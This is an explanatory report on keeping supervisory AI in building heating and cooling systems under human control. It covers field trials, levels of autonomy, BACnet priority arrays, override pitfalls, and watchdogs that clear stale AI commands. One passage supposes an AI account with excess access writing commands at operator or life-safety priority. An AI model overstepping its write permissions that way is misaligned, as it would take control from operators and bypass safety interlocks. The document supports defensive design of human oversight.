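# Keeping AI in buildings and infrastructure under human control after deployment

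## What does AI control in a building, and who answers for it?

A building management system (BMS) is the conventional computer system that monitors and controls a building's boilers, chillers, fans, pumps, dampers and often its lighting. Heating, ventilation and air conditioning (HVAC) use about 38 per cent of the energy consumed in buildings worldwide, according to *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026). A traditional BMS follows rules that engineers write at commissioning and rarely update. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) attributes a good deal of wasted energy to this practice.

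Some owners now put a supervisory AI on top of the BMS to choose setpoints or schedules for the conventional controllers to carry out. A setpoint is the value a controller tries to hold, such as a supply-air temperature of 16 °C. The AI may keep making these choices for years after the engineers who installed it have left, so the people who remain need to know what it can change and how to run the plant without it.

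### One command, from sensor to valve

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) uses an air-handling unit at the British Columbia Institute of Technology in Canada as its reference system. An air-handling unit is a large casing of fans, filters and coils that conditions air and blows it into ducts. This one supplies six classrooms and an office area through seven boxes, whose dampers control how much air enters each zone.

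Suppose a supervisory AI manages such a unit on a warm afternoon. Sensors in the rooms and the duct send readings to the BMS. The AI takes the latest readings and calculates that supply air at 17 °C would be enough, instead of 16 °C. It sends only that number back to the BMS and does not operate the valve itself.

Ordinary software should check the AI's number before it goes further. *Narrow and Deep* (2026), which describes an AI agent for an industrial air-drying plant, sets out such a check in unusual detail. Every command takes the same path. Fixed code first confirms that the agent may change this point and that the new value is within the allowed range. It looks for recent manual commands, and it limits how far a setpoint may move in one step, in an hour and in total, and how soon it may move again. If the command passes, the code sends the value and reads it back from the plant. It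 logs every command, including those it refuses. Rules like these set the AI's operating limits, which are the range of values and actions it may choose without asking.

The new setpoint reaches the local controller, which usually runs a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule. The rule moves the chilled-water valve according to the size of the temperature error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The air leaving the coil is colder than 17 °C, so the valve closes a little.

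Warmer supply air lets the rooms warm slightly, so their dampers open. Pressure in the duct then falls, and the fan speeds up to restore it. ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, describes the same sequence for a rise in cooling load. The chiller may now use less electricity and the fan more. Whether 17 °C was a good choice depends on their combined electricity use, which the AI has to estimate.

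Only the choice of 17 °C in this chain is learned. The sensors, the BMS, the PID rule and the valve are conventional. A setpoint can also change automatically without AI. The US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory simulated a large office under standard control sequences, which used fixed rules to reset supply-air temperature and duct pressure according to demand (PNNL, 2025).

Machine learning can also operate within individual control loops. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe AI that tunes a PID loop and AI that replaces it. The second kind controls the valve directly, so a bad decision reaches the equipment without passing through a conventional controller.

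Network engineers sort the same parts by the Purdue model, the usual way of dividing industrial networks into levels. Level 0 holds the sensors and the valve, Level 1 holds the local controllers, and Level 2 holds the screens and software people use to supervise them. Level 3 holds site-wide functions. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025) puts optimisation systems there, so a supervisory AI that runs on site belongs at that level. Levels 4 and 5 are business networks. Operational technology (OT) means computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment, and it includes both the equipment on the lower levels and the BMS.

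In the model, commands pass down through the levels in turn. An AI that runs in its supplier's cloud does not have to follow that order. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) describes this problem for companies that coordinate many small energy installations over the internet. Their connections span several levels and bypass the OT boundary. A cloud-hosted building AI connects in much the same way. This makes the check at the BMS more important, because it may be the last place where anyone other than the supplier decides what gets through.

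### Planning with a model, learning from results

In the building that *NeurOpt* (2020) describes, a simple thermostat relay switches a heating unit on when the room temperature falls about 1.5 °C below the setpoint and off when it rises about 0.5 °C above. An AI controller above the relay can account for tomorrow's weather, which the relay does not, by moving the setpoint in advance.

Model predictive control (MPC) does so by planning. It needs a model of the building, and the simplest one treats a room as a single store of heat:

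$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = \frac{T_{out}-T}{R} + Q$$

Here $T$ is the room temperature, $T_{out}$ the outdoor temperature, $C$ the heat needed to warm the room by one degree, $R$ the resistance of the walls to heat flow, and $Q$ the heat that equipment, people and sunshine add. The controller uses a weather forecast to calculate the temperatures and energy cost of many possible schedules for the coming hours. It discards schedules that would take the temperature outside the comfort range and picks the cheapest of the rest. It carries out only the first step of that schedule, then repeats the calculation with new readings. The model may come from physics or, as in *NeurOpt*, from a neural network.

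Reinforcement learning (RL) adjusts its choices according to the results of earlier actions. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a system that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, a BMS provider, on the chiller plants of a university and of a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it took in 50 measurements and chose 12 values, some of them setpoints and some on/off commands. Its reward was the energy used in those five minutes, with a minus sign. At each step it sampled 100,000 permitted actions, and a group of neural networks predicted the energy use of each, along with 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. An action survived only if, for every one of the 24,

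$$\mu + \alpha\sigma \le u$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction, $\sigma$ the spread among them, $\alpha$ a factor for caution and $u$ the limit. From the survivors the system normally took the action with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for disagreement among the networks. Now and then it did the opposite and favoured actions on which the networks disagreed, in order to learn from the outcome.

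Trane's BMS still ran its own safety checks and could alter an action before passing it on, so the chiller did not always receive the AI's original action. The BMS could also switch back to its normal rule-based controller, which served as the fallback, the tested conventional control that runs when the AI is stopped or fails.

This design creates two difficulties for the operator, the person on duty who runs the plant. An odd-looking command may be a deliberate experiment rather than a fault. The networks also retrained every day on the latest data, so the controller changed slightly from one day to the next. An MPC system with a fixed model avoids these daily changes, but its model doesn't update when the building changes. Luo and colleagues chose RL partly because MPC requires someone to build, validate and maintain a detailed physical model for each building. Zech and colleagues cite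 comparative work in which planning with a model can do better than RL if the model is accurate.

Large language models play a smaller part. Neubauer and colleagues reviewed 66 studies of their use in HVAC, published between 2023 and March 2026, and none reported sustained operational deployment. They see the models mainly as a way to help people find and interpret building information, and leave high-frequency control to other methods.

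### Effects that nobody can roll back

Restoring the previous version of a building's software after a bad update does not undo the harm already done. Zech and colleagues list energy wasted by heating and cooling at the same time, wear on equipment that switched too often, and the annoyance of people who sat in the cold. They report that this annoyance lasts and often leads operators to disable the system.

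The effects also arrive late, so an operator who judges a command by the room temperature learns very little at first. In the room model above, let $R$ times $C$ equal 20 hours (an illustrative figure), with 21 °C indoors and 1 °C outdoors. If a bad command turns off all the heat, the room cools by about 0.25 °C in the first 15 minutes, a drop that an open door could also cause. The room has cooled by about 1 °C after an hour and 4.4 °C after five hours.

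Equipment in the same building can also differ in age and communication protocol, with 1990s heating and ventilation on one protocol, 2010 lighting on a second and newer sensors on a third. Sensors fail without triggering an alert, and clocks drift out of sync. Neubauer and colleagues add that documentation is often poor after repeated refits, and that connecting everything frequently costs more than the projected savings. A system that worked in one building may therefore need to be rebuilt for another.

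Two control strategies can be compared in a live building by alternating them. Luo and colleagues switched day by day between their AI and the rule-based controller on the same plant, and compared the results. The method is slow, and changes in the weather make the comparison less clear. Still, Zech and colleagues go too far when they call side-by-side testing impossible in buildings on the grounds that neighbouring occupied rooms would suffer from the conflict between strategies.

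The slowness that hides a bad command also limits the harm. In the example above, the operator has hours to turn the heating back on before anything worse than discomfort occurs. Zech and colleagues consider frozen pipes and equipment fires rare, both because of this slowness and because safety interlocks stop equipment from entering a dangerous state whatever the setpoint. ASHRAE's *Design and Application of Controls* calls for multiple safeties on any heating system that burns fuel, in line with local codes. An AI that only chooses setpoints should have no way to change these safeties. Still, "rare" is the judgement of engineers on two Austrian projects rather than a measured failure rate, and they claim no formal empirical method. Failures that only waste energy can also go unreported, because nobody in the building feels them.

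### How much the AI does alone

In the more cautious systems, the AI gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. *IOGRUCloud* (2026), on greenhouse climate control, gives the example of a recommendation to lower the night temperature by 1.5 °C, with a stated confidence of 76 per cent. The grower can accept it, dismiss it, schedule it or ask for an explanation.

When a person must approve each action, the AI prepares the command but cannot send it until the person agrees. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, call this "human in the loop" and reserve it for decisions with grave consequences. Under supervised autonomy ("human on the loop"), the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt or take over. Sharma and Pursiainen think this suits steady operation. Under full autonomy, nobody is routinely involved. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial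 Intelligence* (2023) says people can then only decide whether to use the system and perhaps define its setup.

Some of these won't work for a busy plant. A system that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, more than anyone can consider carefully, and a person who has to approve them all will soon be clicking without reading. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises owners to limit active AI control without a human in the loop. In a building, this probably means that people approve the operating limits and any unusual actions, and the AI acts on its own within those limits. How much it can do without approval can differ between control points. For example, the AI might be free to change a supply-air temperature by a degree but need approval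 to shut down a chiller.

### Watching and being able to intervene

All of these arrangements involve a human, but we can tell little from that alone about who controls the plant. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates control from oversight, which laws and standards tend to run together. Control aims to prevent failures and takes place before or during operation. Oversight means monitoring, reviewing and setting policy, and much of it happens after the fact.

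An energy manager who reads a monthly report has oversight, while the write-path limits in *Narrow and Deep* provide control, even at night when nobody is watching. An operator's override gives them control if the BMS ranks that command above the AI's. An alarm falls between oversight and control. It prevents harm only if someone who hears it can change what happens next, which is why Manheim and Homewood hold that preventive oversight always requires control.

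A stop button, in turn, is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it, and the same paper treats the ability to detect failures as the basic condition of all oversight. Some machines, such as a car's fuel injection, act too fast for a person to step in. Buildings mostly leave time to act, so noticing a failure is likely to be harder than responding to it.

### Who sees what, and who can change it

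Six parties have a hand in the matter. The table gives a typical division; contracts and BMS settings move the lines.

| Party | Usually sees | Usually can change |
|---|---|---|
| Owner, who contracts for the AI | Bills, reports, the contract | The contract, the budget, whether the AI stays |
| Operator, on duty | BMS screens, alarms, complaints | Setpoints, overrides, the switch to the fallback |
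| Integrator, who connects the AI to the BMS | Equipment lists and network, during the project | Which points the AI can write to, and the checks on them |
| Supplier, who provides and maintains the AI | Data from the building, the model's predictions | The model, its training, often its limits |
| Occupants | Their own rooms | A thermostat, if they have one |
| Public authorities | What owners must file or show at inspection | Building codes and legal duties |

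Zech and colleagues write that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort, though their exact duties vary with the country and the system's legal risk class. Yet these managers may have no insight into the model. The supplier can look up why the AI chose 17 °C, but may not know that a damper has been stuck since spring. CISA accordingly tells owners to find out how AI vendors access their data and to secure terms that let the operator disable AI features.

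Sharma and Pursiainen warn that handing operating decisions to AI blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners. The afternoon's single command shows how. Suppose the classrooms overheat. The supplier's model chose 17 °C, the integrator's limits allowed it, the owner accepted both the model and the limits, and the operator on duty did not override the command. CISA's guidance states that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the physical safety of people and property. It leaves the owner to settle with the other parties which humans are responsible, preferably before a problem occurs.

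## What has been deployed, and how long has it been tested?

AI has controlled heating or cooling in data centres, a university campus, a shopping centre, indoor farms and a few homes. Developers have published measured results for some of these systems. Most cover weeks or months, when the people who built the AI were usually still there to repair it. Evidence from after those people have left is much harder to find.

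### From advice to direct control

Google's data centres are the best-known example. *DeepMind AI reduces energy used for cooling Google data centers by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes a system that recommended actions to the managers, who decided whether to carry them out. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind trained a group of neural networks on past sensor readings to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), a building's total energy use divided by the energy its computers use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the recommended actions would keep the data centre within its limits.

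The team tested the system by switching its recommendations on and off in a live data centre, and reported that cooling used 40 per cent less energy. Their chart covers one typical day, and they do not give the length of the whole test. The building's total energy use fell by much less than 40 per cent. Evans and Gao reported a 15 per cent reduction in PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1. In a data centre with a PUE of 1.10 (an illustrative figure), that would reduce the overhead from 0.10 to 0.085 and total energy use by about 1.4 per cent.

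The operators learned from the AI's advice, for example, to spread the cooling load over more machines. But following the advice took too much effort and supervision, so they asked whether the AI could save as much energy without the manual work. According to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018), the AI was directly controlling the cooling in several data centres by August 2018. Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI read thousands of sensors and sent its chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checked them again. Operators supervised the AI and could exit AI control at any time. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported this the same day, using Google's own figures.

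At launch, the plants used 12 per cent less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later the figure was about 30 per cent, although Google had deliberately kept the AI within a narrow range of settings. Gamble and Gao credit the growing stock of training data, and their chart shows savings and data rising together. This is weak evidence that more data caused the savings, since anything else that improved steadily over those months would produce the same pattern. A comparison with past performance also doesn't separate the AI's effect from the effects of repairs and changes in the weather.

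Writers disagree about whether the AI in Google's data centres used reinforcement learning (RL). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it as confirmed RL without a public primary source. Luo and colleagues come close to providing one, because they write that their own RL algorithm is similar to the one in Google's data centres. Lu, Ryu and colleagues (2018) describe another Google system, which controlled temperature and airflow on a server floor. They call it model-predictive control in their title, *Data Center Cooling using Model-predictive Control*, and RL in the abstract. Operators can manage without the label, but they need to know whether the controller keeps learning after installation.

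### Comparisons in the same building

The trials that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane produced better evidence, because the AI and the rule-based controller ran the same plant on alternate days. Each trial lasted three months. The AI used 9 per cent less energy on the university campus and 13 per cent less in the mixed-use building. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every change of controller, so that the previous controller's lingering effects would not distort the results. They then compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

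Before the trials, the partners tuned the rule-based controllers to get the plants ready for AI. The AI was therefore compared with better-tuned controllers than most buildings have, and Luo and colleagues reasonably expect larger savings against an average plant. But some of those larger savings would come from the tuning, which an owner could buy without any AI. The trials did not measure how much the tuning saved.

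The savings grew over time, perhaps because the AI had more data, because engineers fixed software during the trial, or because autumn weather gave it more opportunities to save. They shrank in hot weather under heavy load, when the machines ran near full capacity and the AI had few options. Both trials took place between seasons, so neither covers a whole year.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller experiment in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with a heat pump and an electric backup heater. Each controller changed the thermostat's setpoint once an hour, using a forecast for the next 24 hours. MPC alternated with the ordinary thermostat schedule in early 2023, and RL ran for a month from late January 2025. The occupants set the temperatures they wanted and could fill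 in a survey whenever they felt uncomfortable. The table gives the results, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| | Thermostat alone | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days in the analysis | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor temperature too | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
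| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |

RL looks slightly better on the first measure and slightly worse on the second, but neither difference between the two controllers is statistically significant. The drop from one row to the next matters more, because it suggests that much of the saving, and more than half of it under RL, came from keeping the house cooler. The occupants' preferred temperature averaged 19.5 °C over the day, more than a degree above the average under RL. They complained three times in the RL month, first on the second day, when the house became quite cold. The other two times, the house was at 18 °C, the temperature they had scheduled for that hour.

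A manager who sees only the energy bill cannot tell whether the plant became more efficient or the building got colder. Any report of savings should include indoor temperatures, especially if the supplier's fee depends on those savings.

Published work since the Trane trials is patchy. In March 2026 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* still described those results as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists some other installations. One optimises cooling at the network sites of the telecoms company TELUS, where cooling equipment uses about 40 per cent of the energy. In another, RL agents took over the HVAC system of a 15,000 m² commercial building in Northern Europe in 2020, after training on a simulated copy of it. McArthur, in *Artificial Intelligence and Decarbonisation*,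 reports a 22 per cent saving at a large hospital's chiller plant but describes the project as unpublished, so outsiders cannot check the comparison. Zech and colleagues cite industrial reports of savings across groups of buildings but still call field deployments rare.

### The work behind a deployment

The Indiana experiment is one of the few trials that report how much labour they took. It measures labour in student-days because a third-year PhD student developed each controller as a first real-world deployment. The first predictive controller took about 190 student-days. About 150 of these went on foundations that the team would not have to build again, such as a cloud database, the software architecture and the sensing set-up. The other 40 or so went on work specific to the house: about 20 on fitting models of the building and its equipment, 10 on tuning the controller and 10 on maintaining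 it.

The RL controller took about 45 student-days, but comparing 45 with 190 is unfair because the RL work reused the earlier foundations and some of what the team had learned. For a new house that already has historical data, Mulayim and colleagues estimate nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL, with four of those days going to sensors and the connection to the thermostat in either case. They call the estimate speculative. One engineer-day in the United States can cost more than $1,000, or several years of energy savings in a typical home. A large building has a bigger energy bill to reduce, but also far more equipment to connect.

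The team also reused the MPC code, without tuning it, to control cooling in the same house. This took two days instead of weeks, but the resulting model was too inaccurate to deliver the savings they had reported for heating. So even in a building the engineers already knew, switching from heating to cooling required more work.

After launch, RL stopped five times in its month of operation because an outside software connection or a measurement system failed, and the house lost about seven days of AI control. Each repair took between half a student-day and two student-days, or 2.5 to 10 student-days in total. A research team can handle that much repair work, but the owner of an ordinary building would need to know who would make the repairs and who would pay for them.

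Connection failures do extra damage to a controller that keeps learning. If a command for a warmer setpoint never reaches the thermostat but the software records it as carried out, the house stays cool and the controller wrongly learns that warmer setpoints do not warm the house. Mulayim and colleagues therefore recommend reading the setpoint back before the controller learns from the result. Their own controller learned at least one false relationship, though they do not attribute it to lost commands. Its estimate of solar heating drifted below zero, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, and a fixed rule barred any setpoint below 17 °C regardless of the model's predictions.

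In an earlier comparison of advanced controllers in a commercial test building, failures often came from communication errors rather than from the control algorithms. This is fairly good news for a facilities team, since a broken connection is easier to recognise and repair than a badly trained neural network.

Much of the effort in the Trane trials went into writing down what the AI must not do. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in mathematical form. The final list had 59 limits on the AI's actions, in addition to the 24 on the predicted results of those actions. Some combinations of limits left the AI with no permitted action, so the engineers had to go back and ask the managers which limits they really needed. Other limits were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too.

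Old operating data was of limited help. Luo and colleagues had less than a year of it, and the rule-based controller had repeated many of the same actions throughout. The networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load, often without using the actions at all. Their predictions looked accurate, but a controller can't use such a model to choose between actions. The engineers caught the problem by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as an expert would expect. McArthur warns about building data in general because conventional controls keep a building within a narrow range, so a model trained on its records may be valid only for the way the building already runs.

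### From simulation to a building with people in it

Simulation can help with this shortage because it lets an AI try bad settings without making anyone cold. Teams at the University of Innsbruck and the University of Applied Sciences Burgenland, working with a lighting company, have used it in two Austrian projects. The first, BOREALIS, applies RL to heating, ventilation and lighting. Its early experiments looked promising in simulation, but a real university building differed from the simulation more than the team had expected. People came and went irregularly, and sensors covered only part of the building. The second, ELEVATE, uses a digital twin, a simulation kept up to date with live sensor data. In that project, preparing the building's data for training caused more trouble than the models did.

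Zech and colleagues now use simulation to rule out unsafe or poor controllers early, and then advise cautious deployment with close monitoring. They also want conservative rules to take over from the AI when data quality falls too low. They publish no figures for the gap or for energy savings in either project. Their evidence is structured experience from two continuing projects, which they discussed with facility managers, lighting engineers and integrators, rather than a controlled study. They acknowledge that drawing lessons from their own work invites confirmation bias.

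One of those lessons is that operators disable a system they do not trust, which ends any savings from it. A facility manager has to justify the building's behaviour to its owner and tenants, which is hard when nobody can explain the AI's decisions. The paper does not report how many operators switched an AI off, or for how long, so we cannot tell how common this is.

Published savings can easily leave out days when the controller was off for several hours. Mulayim and colleagues, for example, excluded days on which a controller had run for less than 20 hours. That is sensible for comparing two algorithms, but an owner who wants to know the saving over a year has to include those days, along with any on which the operator switched the controller off in frustration.

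### Seven years in indoor farms

*IOGRUCloud* claims far longer use than any of these trials, saying the system ran the climate in more than 30 commercial indoor farms in eight US states between 2017 and 2024. The paper's author, Andrii Vakhnovskyi, is the founder and chief technology officer of the company that sells the system. A neural network picks the temperature and humidity that should use the least energy while keeping the air as dry as the crop needs, and local controllers hold those values. All of this runs on site, so the farms kept working through internet failures that lasted hours or days.

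The system has four levels of autonomy. It only raises alerts at the first level and recommends changes at the second. At the third, it makes changes itself within limits, such as 2 °C either side of the planned temperature, but may never alter the hours of light. The fourth adds wider optimisation and becomes available after at least three complete growth cycles with documented results.

According to Vakhnovskyi, farms that started with alerts and moved up over several weeks came to trust the system, while those that tried to go straight to the third level resisted it more and overrode it more often. This fits the Austrian experience and gives owners an easy precaution. But he gives no override counts, and the farms that moved faster may have differed in other ways. Fewer overrides also don't have to mean more trust, because the early weeks of alerts may have exposed bad sensors and badly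 chosen limits before the AI could act on them.

The reported savings are 30 to 38 per cent of HVAC energy. At one Illinois farm, operators' monthly hours fell from 480 to 80. The paper compares at least three months of conventional control with the whole period that followed. Three months cannot represent a full year of weather, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The farms also got new sensors and freshly tuned local controllers at the same time as the AI, and each could have saved energy without it. The farms are therefore useful evidence that such a system can stay in service for years, but much weaker evidence of how much energy the AI itself saved. No outside party has confirmed the length of service or the savings.

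### Forty-three days, or rather more

Vakhnovskyi writes that his seven years are about 60 times the combined length of all published field experiments with AI-based HVAC control. He puts that combined length at 43 days, citing Mulayim and colleagues.

Their 43-day total covers much less. It is the sum of four earlier trials of RL in residential buildings, which lasted 3, 5, 5 and 30 days, and it leaves out commercial buildings, MPC and the Indiana experiment itself. It also counts only days of testing, so it excludes the 15 days that the controller in the three-day trial first spent learning in the building.

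The comparison table in *IOGRUCloud* contradicts the wider reading. It lists a 138-day trial of RL in district heating, which sends heat from a shared plant to many buildings, directly below the 43 days for "all field experiments". That trial covered 13 buildings over one heating season. The 43-day figure would be too low even if district heating did not count as ordinary HVAC control, because the two Trane trials cooled commercial buildings for about six months between them. Adding just those two trials to the 43 days gives roughly 225 days and lowers the ratio from 60 to about 11, and a full count would lower it further.

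Calendar days are a crude measure of testing because they ignore the number of sites. The district-heating trial produced nearly 1,800 building-days if all 13 buildings took part throughout. The indoor farms' total would probably still be much higher, though Vakhnovskyi does not say how long the system ran at each farm.

An owner learns more from the longest measured run in a single building and from who looked after the system during it. The Trane trials ran for three months at each site, and in that time engineers made several changes to the software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment. Google's system ran for nine months in the company's own data centres, with its own specialists. The supplier's engineers also supported the farms for all seven years. None of these accounts covers a building whose staff had to run the system after the developers left.

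### Agent products announced in 2026

Suppliers now sell AI agents for buildings, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. In October 2026 the controls company Honeywell introduced Forge Cognition, developed with technology from Nvidia and Dell. According to Climate Control News' *AI platform for facility operations* (2026), the platform combines digital twins with agents that sort building alarms, look for early signs of equipment trouble and help operators simulate energy-saving changes. The agents can also coordinate actions across existing systems. Customers choose a manual, semi-autonomous or autonomous mode, and operators can override the system at any time.

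Honeywell names six pilot sites for its new agents: Nvidia's Voyager campus, the Fairmont Hotel in Dubai, the NEX shopping mall in Singapore, Vanderbilt University in the United States, and its own campuses in Bangalore and Richardson, Texas. The announcement also mentions more than 300,000 sites where Honeywell's equipment is already installed, but the agents are on trial only at the six pilot sites.

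A month later the company added EBI One, a control platform that uses Forge Cognition to assess results and inform operators' actions. Climate Control News' *AI-powered building operations* (2026) also reports that Honeywell expects to unveil Niagara 5, a new version of the software framework that many suppliers use to connect building systems, in early 2027. The article presents both products as steps towards autonomous buildings.

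Neither report gives a measured saving, a trial length or a comparison with conventional control. Honeywell describes the override without an account of an operator using it when something had gone wrong. Most of the listed uses would help a person decide, and a pilot could succeed at all of those without the AI changing a setpoint. A prospective buyer should therefore ask each pilot site how many hours the system has spent in autonomous mode and how often the staff took back control.

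## How does an operator override the AI, and what controls the building next?

An operator who disagrees with the AI usually types a new value on a building management system screen. In many buildings, the controller keeps both the operator's command and the AI's, and follows the one with higher priority. These priorities also determine which command it follows when the operator withdraws the override or the AI stops working.

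### Sixteen levels of priority

BACnet, a standard maintained by ASHRAE, is a common protocol that building controllers and software use to exchange readings and commands. Each "commandable" value has a table of 16 slots called a priority array, in which slot 1 has the highest priority and slot 16 the lowest. Each slot contains either a commanded value or Null, meaning no command at that level. The controller continuously checks the table and uses the value in the lowest-numbered filled slot. To release a command, the sender writes Null to the slot that holds it. ASHRAE (2025) quotes these rules in an official interpretation of the standard. If all 16 slots are Null, the controller uses a stored default called Relinquish_Default, according to the OPC Foundation's *Command Prioritization*.

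Five of the levels have standard uses. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands, level 2 for automatic ones, level 5 for critical equipment control, level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for the manual operator. The rest are unassigned. Chipkin's *What is a BACnet priority array?* and Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays*, both from companies that sell BACnet products, give the same list. Level 6 keeps a machine running, or stopped, long enough to avoid damage from rapid switching. A stop command at level 8 may therefore have no effect for several minutes, which can puzzle an operator who doesn't know about level 6.

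The names of the priority levels don't restrict who can use them. Any BACnet device or program can write to another device's writable values, according to Chipkin's *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, so an AI with too much access could write at level 8 or even level 1. In the Siemens system, a user's privileges determine which levels that user can command. An integrator should restrict the AI's account to one level, lower in priority than the operator's, and test that it cannot write at any other.

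Makers also use the free levels differently. By default, the automation company Beckhoff puts personal safety at level 1, plant safety at 3, a manual override at the equipment at 7, a remote manual override at 8 and ordinary control programs at 15. An AI at level 10 fits this scheme, ranking below both manual overrides and above the ordinary program. But in one Schneider Electric system, controllers write at level 10 unless the programmer specifies another level. The slot for each level holds only one value, so the AI and the ordinary program would keep overwriting each other, and clearing the slot would delete whichever value arrived last.

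Some setpoints have no priority array. Physical outputs, such as a valve position, always have one, but controllers usually store setpoints as software values, and the manufacturer decides whether those have one. Without the array, the controller uses whichever value was written last, so an operator's override lasts only until the AI's next command, perhaps five minutes later.

A program that tries to release the AI's last command on such a setpoint can log success while the command stays in force. Under an addendum to the 2016 standard, devices are supposed to ignore the Null and report success, a rule meant to eliminate needless error messages. ASHRAE's 2025 interpretation limits the rule to values that a manufacturer could have made commandable, which include these setpoints. Integrators can find them before handover by checking which setpoints lack the Priority_Array and Relinquish_Default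 properties. For those setpoints, the BMS needs its own switch to choose between the AI's value and values from other sources.

### One chilled-water setpoint

Suppose a chilled-water setpoint has a priority array. The AI writes 7.5 °C at level 10, the BMS's ordinary program writes 7.0 °C at level 15, and the stored default is 6.0 °C. On a humid afternoon the rooms feel clammy, so the operator writes 6.5 °C at level 8, because colder water removes more moisture from the air. These temperatures are illustrative.

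| Event | Level 8: operator | Level 10: AI | Level 15: BMS program | Setpoint in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI runs normally | empty | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 °C |
| The operator overrides the AI | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.5 °C |
| The operator releases the override | empty | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 °C |
| The AI's server dies | empty | 7.5 (stale) | 7.0 | 7.5 °C |
| Someone clears level 10 | empty | empty | 7.0 | 7.0 °C |
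| Someone clears level 15 too | empty | empty | empty | 6.0 °C (default) |

Releasing the override gives the setpoint back to the AI, not to conventional control as an operator might expect. The AI may have changed its setpoint during the override. If it has moved to 8.5 °C, the release immediately raises the setpoint in effect by 2 °C.

Operators can easily get the release wrong. If an operator types 7.5 at level 8 to "put things back", that is a second override, and it will hold the setpoint at 7.5 °C whatever the AI does next. If the operator writes a Null without stating a level, it goes to level 16, the standard's default, so the override at level 8 remains.

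When the AI's server fails, 7.5 °C stays at priority level 10 because the priority rules put no time limit on a command. The BMS program may calculate a better value at level 15 all afternoon without affecting the chiller. Nothing looks wrong on the screen, because 7.5 °C is plausible and was a sensible choice on the cool morning when the AI wrote it.

Some devices record when each command arrived, but an operator has to check the right property. Suppose the AI writes its last command at level 10 at 9:00 and then fails, and an operator applies an override at 13:00 and releases it at 15:00. The AI's command is now back in force, but a property called Last_Command_Time reads 15:00, which makes the six-hour-old command look new. According to ASHRAE (2020), this property gives the time of the release, not of the original command. Another property, Command_Time_Array, keeps a separate time for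 each level and would show 9:00 for level 10. A third records the source of the last command at each level, according to documentation from the software company Elipse. The standard's wording leaves some doubt about whether the recorded time changes when an AI repeats the same value, so an integrator should test this before using a command's age to detect a failed server.

In the case of the forgotten override, the operator goes home without releasing the 6.5 °C setpoint, and it is still in force in November. The chiller has spent months making colder water than the building needed. The AI still sends commands to level 10, so its own status page may show it working normally. Turning the AI off wouldn't help, because the override at level 8 also outranks the fallback at level 15. If the AI learns from results and records its own commands instead of the setpoint in use, it will learn from months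 of false data, much as lost commands could mislead the controller in the Indiana house.

### Making old commands go away

A server that has failed can't clear its own commands, so another device has to detect the failure. The usual method is a heartbeat, a number that the AI changes in the BMS every time it finishes a decision. A small program in a local controller, called the watchdog, checks that the number keeps changing. If the number stops changing, the watchdog clears the AI's commands by writing Null at level 10, and the BMS program takes over.

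The time limit should be long enough that a brief network dropout doesn't cause a needless handback, but short enough that a stale command doesn't stay in force for long. For an AI that acts every five minutes, three missed heartbeats would be a reasonable limit in an ordinary building. In the room model from the first section, the room cooled by 0.25 °C in 15 minutes without any heat. A hall full of servers heats up much faster and needs a shorter limit.

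A heartbeat shows only that the software is running. An AI can keep sending one while using sensor readings that froze an hour ago, so the watchdog should also check the age of the readings. *IOGRUCloud* lists hardware watchdog timers among its safety systems. This different kind of watchdog commonly restarts a computer that has stopped responding. A restart may bring the AI back, but it does not by itself clear the old 7.5 °C from the slot.

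Commands can also expire. For example, the AI sends a setpoint of 7.5 °C that is valid for 15 minutes, and a local program clears the slot unless the AI renews the command. This protects against a server failure without a separate heartbeat. Like a heartbeat, though, it depends on a program at the building, because BACnet's priority rules include no expiry.

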